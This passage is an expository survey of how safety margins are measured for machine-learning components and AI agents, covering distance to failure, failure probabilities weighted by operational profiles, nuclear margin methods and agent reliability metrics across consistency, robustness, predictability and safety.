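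### Minimal distance to failure in code generation

Text has no equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, a paper last revised in November, adapt the definition to language models that write programs. For a model M, an original task description t and a scenario s containing the inputs D^s, the minimal distance to failure is

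Δ(t, M) = min over x in D^s of { ‖x, t‖ : M fails on x }.

‖x, t‖ is the distance between two descriptions, and the scenario limits which changes count. In this study, only word choice varies. "Failure" means that the program written for x behaves differently from the one written for t. Paul and colleagues also define a maximal safe distance, up to which every tested description works. In a continuous space, this equals the distance to the nearest failure, but the two distances can differ for sentences because there may be nothing to test between two neighbouring ones.

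In one study, researchers took 900 Java programming tasks and replaced words in the descriptions with others that a language-statistics model places nearby. They tested the rewritten descriptions in order of distance from the original until the generated program's behaviour changed, which took fewer than 17 queries per task on average. The four models they tested, Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, are all old now. Typically, replacing two or three words with the second or third nearest alternatives was enough to cause a failure. Harder tasks failed after smaller changes, with a correlation of about −0.98 between task complexity and Euclidean distance to failure for each model.

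Gemini Pro had the largest average Euclidean distance, 0.53 compared with 0.40 for Llama 2, but the strength of the evidence for such a ranking depends on the distance measure. A measure based on meaning showed statistically significant differences between Gemini Pro and each of the three other models. Most of the other measures did not, and two showed no significant differences between any of the models.

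The definition measures changes in behaviour, not errors, so there is no failure if both programs are wrong in the same way. One of the rewritten descriptions changes "replace a specified character with another character" to "replace a specified protagonist while another character", and a different program may be a reasonable response to that. Paul and colleagues keep such sentences because people make mistakes too, but some of the measured distances therefore reflect a change in the task. Their scores are averages over tasks, whereas M, as defined at the start of this section, is a minimum.

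### The local action margin

Perturbations can also enter after the network has produced its output. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It produces numbers on a standard scale, and a settings file converts them into physical actions. For each direction of movement, the file holds a low value q₀₁ and a high value q₉₉ from the training data, and the robot executes

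action = q₀₁ + z(q₉₉ − q₀₁),

where z is the network's output. If z is 0.5, a range from −0.2 to 0.6 gives an action of 0.2, and a range from −0.4 to 1.2 gives 0.4. With the wrong file, the same network would move the arm twice as far.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, defines a local action margin for this situation. If a\* is an action that keeps the task on course in state s, and A_fail(s) is the set of actions that ruin it, the margin is

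m(s, a\*) = inf over a in A_fail(s) of ‖a − a\*‖,

the distance from the successful action to the nearest ruinous one ("inf" is the greatest lower bound, which here plays the part of a minimum). A change of settings that moves the action further than this can turn success into failure.

Tai tested the idea in simulation with recorded demonstrations of robot tasks. He converted them to the standard scale and replayed them with settings files from related data sets, which someone might copy by mistake. In one group of tasks, all 28 demonstrations succeeded with the correct settings and 2 succeeded with the wrong ones. In another, success fell from 26 out of 26 to none. No network ran in these tests. A live policy would receive feedback as the arm went off course, and might correct the error or make it worse. Tai did not measure the local action margin. The results show that changing the settings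 alone can make a previously successful sequence of outputs fail, so a safety case that identifies only the network's weights is incomplete.

Tai also moved the settings gradually from right to wrong. In the first group, successes fell from 28 to 17, 7 and 0, then rose to 2. The distance to the nearest failure is therefore of little use for predicting what happens beyond it, where some larger changes may succeed again.

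### Searching for the hazard boundary

In a car, a wrong output from the object detector is dangerous only in some situations. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents MLCSHE, a method that searches for the hazard boundary. This boundary consists of the combinations of driving scenario and detector output at which the whole car passes from safe to unsafe.

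In their experiment, seven values describe the scenario, including the road, the weather and the time of day. Another 22 describe the type, position and movement of up to two objects that the detector reports. The car fails if it comes within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front. Each simulation takes about five minutes, so nobody could test more than a tiny part of this 29-dimensional space.

Pedestrians in the simulator move at random, so simulations of two similar points can end differently. Sharifi and colleagues therefore place the boundary where the share of unsafe outcomes among neighbouring points crosses a chosen level, here 10%. They score each point by how far the unsafe share around it could be from 10%, given statistical uncertainty. The search keeps a population of scenarios and another of detector outputs. It pairs scenarios with detector outputs, simulates the pairs, and breeds new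 candidates from the best-scoring ones.

With 1,300 simulations per run, MLCSHE found an average of 82 clearly distinct points near the boundary at one typical setting, compared with 26 for a standard genetic algorithm and about 5 for random search. Under a much stricter definition of "near", only the genetic algorithm found any points. Under the strictest definition, no method found any, because 1,300 simulations left too much uncertainty about each neighbourhood.

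The search sets the detector's outputs directly, so some of its boundary points may require errors that a particular detector would never make. This matters less for the intended use, a runtime monitor that works for any detector, than it would for a test of one product. The search also can't prove that the regions between boundary points are safe, however many points it finds.

### Distance in pixels and distance in risk

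One objection to this approach is that the distances have little to do with danger. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Brightening it by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change of length 1.52, more than the certified radius of 1.16. Suppose a distant pedestrian in a dark coat covers 30 pixels and differs from the background by 0.1 in each colour value. Erasing the pedestrian is a smaller change, of length 0.95, so a classifier certified to radius 1.16 would have to assign the same label with and without the pedestrian.

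Errors also differ in their consequences. Sharifi and colleagues mention a car that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and stops, which does no harm. Using physical units helps but does not remove the problem, because the direction of a change can matter as much as its size. In Tai's first group of tasks, one wrong settings file shifted the actions by 0.152 on average and left 8 of 28 demonstrations successful, while another shifted them by only 0.132 and left 5 successful.

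Defenders of this approach can reply, as defenders of spare capacity do, that the margin should be measured for the whole system, in metres of clearance or loss of tyre grip. Bensalem and colleagues likewise combine analysis of the component with analysis of the system around it. This reply works well for the reachability value and temporal-logic requirements, but less well for certified radii in pixels. A certified radius guarantees that small changes of one kind cannot alter an answer, but it gives no reason to think that a larger radius makes a car safer.

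### Covering the envelope

A certified radius applies to one image, so a detector certified on 10,000 test images has no guarantee for a new image taken in drizzle at dusk. Certifying enough points to cover all conditions quickly becomes impractical. If each condition runs from 0 to 1 and a certificate at one point covers 0.05 on either side, two conditions need 100 points and ten conditions need ten billion. Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025) acknowledge this limit in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*. Their safety filter for a flexible aircraft wing relies on a bound on how fast the output can change with the state, and it guarantees safe actions only for states near those in the training data.

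Closed-loop verification partly addresses this problem because it covers whole regions at once. The camera-based braking study covered every distance up to 60 m and every speed up to 30 m/s. But it replaced the camera with a second network that generated images from the distance and four other numbers. The proofs hold for those generated images, so they cover rain only to the extent that the network can reproduce it.

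The definition of M raises a further difficulty. In a series of images in which a pedestrian gradually fades into the dark, a classifier has to switch from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" somewhere, and at the switch the distance to a different answer is zero. If the envelope contains such a series, the smallest distance over the whole envelope is zero for every classifier that can tell the two apart. The definition works better for the complete car, which can slow down when an image is ambiguous and so stay well away from a collision. Even for the car, M is positive only if the envelope contains no failures. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect learned component exists for any real-world task.

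### Rare worst cases

The last objection is that the nearest failure may almost never occur. A detector might fail on an image very close to an ordinary one, but only if thousands of pixels change in a precise pattern that rain and headlights would practically never produce. Bensalem and colleagues define a component's error as the sum of its mistakes, each weighted by the probability of the input in the operational profile, so such a failure adds almost nothing to the total. The minimum distance ignores these probabilities, and developers who rely on it may spend their effort on a failure that drivers will almost never encounter.

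Rare failures can still matter. An attacker can deliberately produce the precise pattern that causes one. A condition that occurs on one trip in a million will occur about once a week in a fleet that makes a million trips a week. The operational profile is also an estimate, and it is least reliable for rare conditions because they supply the least data. A proof that covers every case within a region is therefore valuable, because it remains valid however often each case occurs.

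Such proofs are available only for small systems and short periods, and some failures will remain in larger systems. Sharifi and colleagues allow up to 10% of outcomes to be unsafe in a region they treat as safe, and probabilistic robustness allows a small share of perturbations to cause failure. Once engineers accept some failures, they need to know how often those failures will happen in use and what rate is too high.

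## The margin as a failure probability below a target

Reliability assessors measure the margin as the gap between a system's failure probability and a target. Because capacity and demand both vary, they estimate how often demand will exceed capacity and assess how much evidence supports the estimate.

### The reliability index

If C is the capacity and D is the demand, the margin M = C − D has a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The reliability index is

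β = μ/σ,

the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If C and D vary independently, σ is the square root of σ_C² + σ_D², so 8 m of variation in detection range and 6 m in stopping distance give a σ of 10 m. If M also follows a normal distribution, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), with Φ defined as for the certified radius.

On a wet day, the braking car's mean margin is 15 m. The earlier failure rate of about 7% assumed a standard deviation of 10 m, which gives β = 1.5. With the same mean margin but a standard deviation of 5 m, β is 3 and the probability of failure is about 0.13%, roughly a fiftieth as high.

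A smaller margin can also be safer if it varies less. The car has only about 11 m to spare on a dry night, but if that distance had a standard deviation of 3 m, β would be 3.8 and the car would fail in fewer than one stop in 10,000.

A normal distribution may describe a learned component's performance poorly. Suppose a detector's range on wet days usually has a mean of 75 m and a standard deviation of 5 m, but in 1% of approaches the detector misses the pedestrian entirely. The car then fails in about 1.1% of stops, eight times the rate an engineer would calculate from the ordinary approaches alone. If the engineer includes the misses in the mean and standard deviation, β falls to about 1.6, which would imply a failure probability of 5.6%, about five times the actual rate. Engineers can reliably estimate failure probability from β only if they know the shape of the distribution.

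### Weighting by the operational profile

To get a figure for the whole system, the assessor estimates a failure probability θ_k for each condition k and weights it by p_k, its share in the operational profile:

θ_sys = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K.

In the braking example, a demand is an occasion on which the car must make a full stop from 20 m/s. Suppose 70% of demands arise on dry days, 20% on dry nights, 8% on wet days and 2% on wet nights. The average margin, weighted by this profile, is about +32 m, but the car hits the obstacle on every wet-night demand, so it fails on 2% of all demands. If wet nights made up 10% of demands and the other conditions shrank in proportion, the same car would fail on 10% of demands, although its average margin would still be about +28 m.

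These figures give each condition one fixed margin. The next table adds variation, with an invented standard deviation of 10 m in every condition.

| Condition | Share of demands | Mean margin | Failure probability | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | +41 m | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Dry night | 20% | +11 m | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| Wet day | 8% | +15 m | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Wet night | 2% | −15 m | 93.3% | 1.9% |

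The total is now about 4.9%. Dry nights account for more of the failures than wet nights because they are ten times as common, even though their mean margin is positive. An engineer with time to improve performance in only one condition might prevent more collisions by choosing dry nights. The crash rates of driverless-car fleets are also averages over a profile, so they depend on where and when the cars drove.

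### The 3/n rule

It takes many tests to show that a failure probability is low. A system with failure probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, an assessor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

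A separate claim about wet nights requires 3,000 stops on wet nights. Since 2% of stops happen on wet nights, a developer who relied on ordinary driving would need 150,000 stops in total. A car that has made 3,000 ordinary stops without a failure has made only about 60 of them on wet nights, so its failure probability on wet nights could still be 5%. Developers can save time by deliberately driving on wet nights or by simulating them, but they must then show that these nights resemble the ones their customers will drive in.

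The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the system stays the same. Replaying one recording to a fixed network 3,000 times counts as one test. Retraining can change the network's output for any input, so strictly speaking, the test count has to restart after retraining.

### From a safety target to a requirement on a model

Statistics alone cannot set the acceptable failure probability. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, list several principles that regulators use to set it. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Another principle compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the group least likely to die. For many learned systems, Dong and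 colleagues favour average human performance as the benchmark. For an underwater inspection vehicle, this would be the performance of human divers and the operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but Dong and colleagues caution that records of their performance may be lacking.

Developers need to translate a failure target for the whole system into a performance requirement for the learned component. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to allot 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this figure to allow for an average of two signs per flight,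 giving a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

As the aircraft approaches a sign, the detector processes 12 images. The system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so it takes 7 misses to cause a failure. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the failure probability is

P(at least 7 misses) = Σ from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

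where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows. A detector can therefore miss the sign in one image out of ten and still be good enough for this system.

The difference between 0.124 and 0.1 also determines how much test data the developers need. Pai wants at most one chance in 1,000 that the test result is off from the true miss rate by more than 0.012, half that difference. A standard statistical bound then requires at least 26,393 independent samples.

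The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Successive images of the same sign look alike, so a detector that misses a faded sign once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, the detector would miss one sign in ten in all 12 images. The miss rate per image would still be 0.1, but the system would fail on 10% of approaches, 500 times the target. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but replies that the calculation only sets the requirements, which developers must then verify on realistic sequences. This is reasonable, but it means that the requirement on single images cannot replace a test of the whole sequence. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that the system meets the target would take 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Pai also leaves false alarms to later work.

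### Probabilistic robustness and the Reliability Assessment Model

A correct answer to one image is weak evidence about slightly different images. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviews a way of measuring what happens around each test image. The probabilistic robustness of a model f at an input x is

PR(x, γ) = the probability that f(x′) = f(x),

where x′ is a random perturbation of x, no further than γ from it. Unlike a certified radius, it measures the share of changes that leave the answer unaltered. For systems that nobody is attacking, Zhao considers the share more useful, because developers need the risk to be acceptably small rather than zero.

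Estimating the share of perturbations that cause an error is slow when errors are rare. If one perturbation in a million causes an error, plain random sampling needs about a million trials to find a single case. Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks the search into stages. At each stage, it keeps the tenth of the samples closest to causing an error and generates new samples from them. Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

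The result depends on which random changes the researchers choose. Of the 15 papers on estimation that Zhao lists, 12 add random noise of limited size to the input, and only two use changes such as rotation. A model that withstands 99.9% of random noise may still perform poorly in light rain.

Dong and colleagues combined this kind of evidence with the operational profile in their Reliability Assessment Model, an early method for estimating the probability that a classifier will get its next input wrong. They illustrate it with points in a square, which the classifier must sort into two classes. The method has four steps:

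1. Divide the space of inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. In the example, this gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the share of use that falls in each cell, Op_i, by replacing every recorded input with a small, smooth hump and adding up the humps.
3. Estimate each cell's failure rate, λ_i, by classifying random points from the cell and counting the wrong answers.
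4. Add up the products, λ = Σ Op_i λ_i, and use the uncertainty in both estimates to calculate an upper bound on λ.

In the example, the plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%, while the weighted figure was 0.49%. The classifier made most of its errors near the border between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

Images have far too many cells to test them all. For the simulated underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues trained a second network to compress each 256-by-256-pixel colour image into eight numbers. They estimated the profile in this smaller space and tested a random sample of cells.

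Their experiments also show why a larger distance to failure need not mean fewer failures. Adversarial training made the models more reliable in most of the experiments. But for a ground vehicle that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign, it reduced average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81 on ordinary images. Dong and colleagues conclude that losing accuracy to gain robustness in this way can make a system less reliable overall. They also note that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust and almost useless, so their third step checks answers against the correct label and not just for consistency.

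Most cells, however, contain no recorded input to supply the correct label, so the method uses the label that the classifier gives most often in that cell. If the classifier is wrong throughout a region with no data, for example because it never recognises dark coats on wet nights, the method will count its errors as correct answers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest asking people to label such regions. Until someone does, the estimate is least trustworthy in the conditions where testers have the least data.

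### Failures with a common cause

Designers often try to lower a system's failure probability by adding redundant components. If three components each fail independently on 5% of demands and a majority vote decides, the system fails on about 0.7% of demands. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail, the figure rises to about 1.1%. If all failures are shared, it is 5%, the same as for a single component.

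In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, published in November, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues apply this reasoning to language-model agents. Their formula for each group of demands is

θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Q,

where Q is the probability that at least two of the three agents fail, including failures with a common cause, and θ_V is the probability that the voting step itself fails. However many agents the designer adds, the system's failure probability cannot fall below θ_V.

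The agents had to read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard statements for each substance. The researchers ran each of three models ten times on each of nine substances. On substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The researchers then combined the three models' separate results, assuming that 80% of demands would be of this harder kind.

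| Configuration | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| Best agent alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Middle agent alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Worst agent alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, voting step fails on 0.1% of demands | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, voting step fails on 5% of demands | 8.3% to 10.8% |

Voting protected the system against the worst agent but was not clearly better than using the best agent alone. If the voting step itself failed on 5% of demands, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle agent. Common-cause failures made little difference here, raising the upper figure for the vote from 6.2% to at most 7.2%, because the model caps their probability at the strongest agent's failure probability, which was already very low. They would matter much more with three equally good agents.

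The actual votes went wrong only once in 90 runs, when a server error removed one agent's answer and one of the two remaining agents left out a hazard statement. The formula does not include this situation, so its estimate of a combined system's failure probability is only as accurate as the list of ways the parts can interact. Nine substances are also a small sample. When the researchers counted each substance as one test instead of ten, the ranges for the best agent and the vote overlapped.

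### All event sequences in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers had to combine many different conditions long before learned components became common. Traditionally, they analyzed a few chosen accidents and checked that quantities such as the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding stayed below fixed limits. By the late 1990s, regulators were worried that margins could shrink even in plants that met every limit. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) lists higher power output, longer plant life and more intensive use of fuel as possible causes, and adds that the combined effect of several changes may exceed the sum of their separate effects. It treats this erosion as a possibility that existing methods might miss, not as a measured loss.

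Better calculations contributed to the loss of margin. Early computer models were designed to overestimate temperatures, so plants that met the limit in those models had a large hidden reserve. More realistic models predicted lower temperatures, and operators used the difference to justify raising the plants' output. The plants still met the limit but operated closer to it.

The cladding limit is 1,204 °C. Suppose that the peak temperature in one accident averages 1,000 °C, with a standard deviation of 50 °C, and that a power increase raises the average to 1,080 °C. The plant passes both times, because the temperature stays below the limit with more than 95% probability. But the probability of exceeding the limit rises roughly 300-fold, from about 0.002% to 0.66%.

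The task group's method would detect this change. It covers every credible sequence of events, including those in which safety equipment fails, and calculates

F = Σ f_i q_i,

where f_i is how often sequence i occurs per year and q_i is the probability that the limit is exceeded in it. This is the same kind of sum as for the braking car, with frequencies in place of shares. Earlier probabilistic assessments had usually classed each sequence as entirely safe or entirely damaging. They would have counted the sequence in the invented case as safe both before and after the power increase.

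To express how sure they are of F, the analysts separate chance, such as whether a pump starts, from ignorance, such as how accurate a heat-transfer formula is. An outer loop of calculations tries plausible values for what the analysts do not know, and an inner loop calculates F for each. This gives them a range of frequencies, which more research can narrow. A later pilot project applied the method to the Zion nuclear power plant with a 10% power increase, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Task Group on Safety Margin Applications and Assessment (SM2A)*.

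Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026) presented a related method in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*. They simulated a leak in a reactor's cooling circuit and calculated the probability that the cladding would stay below a cautious limit of 600 °C. This probability was 0.9998 for all configurations of the emergency pumps combined, but 0.8333 when only the low-pressure pumps worked. That configuration had a probability of 0.12%, so it barely affected the combined figure, like the wet nights in the braking example. The paper reports both figures and includes a separate search for the most severe combination of conditions.

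The sensitivity analysis used 59 simulations per configuration, the smallest number that gives 95% confidence of covering at least 95% of cases. The 3/n rule gives almost the same number, since 3/59 is about 5%.

This approach suits a power plant because its engineers can list the pumps, valves and pipes whose failure could start or worsen an accident, and they have records of how often these parts fail. Developers of an autonomous car have no comparable list of the kinds of clothing, headlights and drizzle it will encounter.

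### When the profile is a guess

Every weighted sum in this section depends on an operational profile, and for a new product the profile is partly a guess. The profile also changes when people buy the car in rainier towns, a taxi company starts to run it at night, or winter comes. In the braking example, the failure probability is proportional to the share of wet nights, so an assessor who reports that share as 2% when it is really 10% understates the risk by a factor of five.

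One response is to replace the single profile with a range. If a log of M demands contains m_k in condition k, the method in *More Agents, More Reliable?* places the expected share of that condition between

m_k/(s + M) and (m_k + s)/(s + M),

where s is the weight given to prior beliefs, expressed as a number of demands. With s = 2, a log of 50 stops that includes one wet night gives a range of 1.9% to 5.8%. A log of 1,000 stops with 20 wet nights gives 2.0% to 2.2%. For the braking car, the failure probability has the same range.

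The range allows for different prior beliefs but not for sampling error in the log. A true share of 2.5% could easily produce 20 wet nights in 1,000 stops, so a cautious assessor would widen the second range. The agent study used an assumed range instead of a log. When the researchers let the share of easy substances vary from 5% to 35%, the interval for the voted system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so uncertainty about the agents still mattered more than uncertainty about their use. For the braking car, uncertainty about use matters more, because the car fails on every wet night and, with fixed margins, never otherwise. An assessor who assumes nothing about the profile can quote only the failure probability of the worst condition, which for this car is 100%.

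Assessors can also update the profile while the system is in use. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating it continuously from incoming data and using a statistical test to detect sudden changes. The data need no labels, since a record of rain and darkness is enough to show that wet nights have become more common.

The failure probabilities may also need updating. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulation of cars that follow one another closely and read speed-limit signs. A monitor compares the colours in each new image with those in the training images. If the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, it marks the sign reading as unreliable. A probabilistic model then combines this warning with the car's speed, its distance from the car in front and the quality of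 its sensors to estimate how safe the situation is. If the sign reading is unreliable, the car falls back on simpler cruise control.

Such a monitor detects only unfamiliar images, so it would raise no alarm if the training data included many wet nights but the detector still performed badly on them. Updating from experience also takes time. If wet nights rose to 10% of use, the braking car would have about ten collisions in the first 100 stops. Developers could detect the change sooner from weather records, and they can predict winter, so re-estimation works best for conditions that someone can measure before the system encounters them.

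Software agents are harder to assess this way because developers often have no logs that resemble future use. Developers can still measure how consistent an agent's answers are, or how well it handles reworded instructions, before they know how often each task will come up.

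## The margin as a set of properties, each above a threshold

Some researchers say a system has a margin if it meets a minimum on each of several properties, such as giving the same result on repeated attempts and coping with reworded instructions. If s_i is the score for property i and t_i is the minimum, the margin for that property is s_i − t_i, and the system passes only if every margin is zero or more. Suppose three properties each have a minimum of 0.75. An agent that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.62 fails, although its average of 0.84 is higher than that of an agent that passes with 0.80, 0.82 and 0.81.

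Rabanser and colleagues have developed this approach in detail for software agents. They derived four dimensions of reliability, divided into twelve measures, from requirements that aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries share.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. The main measure is outcome consistency,

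C_out = (1/T) Σ over t of (2p̂_t − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of runs on task t that succeed. A task contributes 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Take two agents that each succeed in 60% of runs. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks, its C_out is 1, and a manager can keep the other tasks away from it. If the other agent solves every task in three runs out of five, its C_out is 0.04, and no choice of tasks would help. Further measures compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it spends.

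Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change:

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc₀, 1).

Acc₀ is the accuracy under normal conditions. Rabanser and colleagues calculate separate ratios for tool faults, for changes to data formats or tool interfaces, and for reworded instructions that keep the same meaning. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

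Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help identify the failures. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. If it reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.97.

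Safety has a narrow meaning here, covering how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm results. The score is

R_Saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

S_comp is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. For the remaining tasks, 1 − S_harm is the average severity of each task's worst violation, counted as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98.

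### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

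Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random word choice in models that allowed it, but results could still vary with factors such as rounding and server load. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote five new versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

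To test tool faults, the researchers made each tool call fail with probability 0.2, imitating timeouts, server errors and similar problems. The test was milder than that rate suggests, because the published pseudocode gives a failed call up to three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of calls fail permanently. An agent that made 20 calls would have at least one permanent failure in about a third of its runs.

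### Uneven progress over 24 months

Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but note that the test method and the difficulty of the benchmarks may also contribute.

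| Dimension | Result in newer models |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Little improvement, and outcomes still vary between runs |
| Robustness | Near the maximum for tool faults and changed formats, but very uneven for reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Better calibration; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

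Low consistency matters more when a user needs every attempt to succeed. An agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handled technical failures well but had trouble with informal wording. The simulated faults were mild, which may explain part of the contrast.

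Poor discrimination limits how much an agent's confidence can help a human supervisor. For most models on τ-bench, a supervisor who took over the tasks with the lowest stated confidence would have caught no more failures than one who chose tasks at random.

The finding that reliability lags accuracy needs some qualification. The predictability score partly depends on accuracy, since a calibrated agent that always reports the same confidence scores 0.79 if it is right 70% of the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time. Some of the improvement in predictability may therefore reflect improved accuracy. Results on other benchmarks also differ. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Agents there succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence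 of only 32.1%. Such underconfidence mainly wastes a reviewer's time, but a calibration score penalises it as heavily as overconfidence, which lets errors through.

In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they might be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability might also stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Reliability could also be improving quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The newest models in the final study date from April and May 2026,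 so it doesn't show how later models behave.

### Why safety stays out of the average

An agent that behaves safely in 99% of tasks and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were all 0.80, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat any deterioration in it as a breach of a hard constraint.

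A separate threshold for each property prevents good scores elsewhere from hiding a danger, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as the catastrophic agent, so a minimum safety score cannot distinguish between them. A separate limit on high-severity violations would distinguish them.

Such a limit is hard to check with a small benchmark. The 26 airline tasks, run five times each, give 130 runs. If none contained a severe violation, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below about 2.3%, or below about 11% if the five runs of each task count as a single test. By comparison, aviation's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

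### Recoverability and governability

Pan and colleagues require any reliability claim to be supported by a definition of failure, an operational envelope and documented evidence. For systems that act on their surroundings or keep a memory, they add two dimensions, recoverability and governability. Recoverability is how well operators can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and its measures include the average times to detect and repair one. Two agents may delete the wrong file equally often, but the deletions do much less harm on a system that can restore the file within a minute. Governability is how well people can audit and restrict the system's decisions over time, for example by tracing where a stored fact came from and deleting it when the law requires.

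They also define failure more strictly than most benchmarks do. A correct answer reached through invalid reasoning counts as a failure, while an agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and asks a person for help counts as reliable. The same runs can therefore score differently under different definitions of failure.

Pan and colleagues' worked example uses reports from driverless cars tested on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. This testing is the envelope, and a failure is a disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode. The evidence is the 479 disengagements and the miles driven.

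| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (could be chance) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Its apparent improvement could be due to chance, because its monthly figures varied about twice as much as the simplest statistical model assumes. The result also depends on what counts as a failure, since a disengagement is not a crash and the count misses dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupted. A company could meet a limit on disengagements partly by having its test drivers intervene less often.

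### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, propose a standard document that states what one deployed agent may do and what evidence supports the claim that it does so reliably. The claim has four parts:

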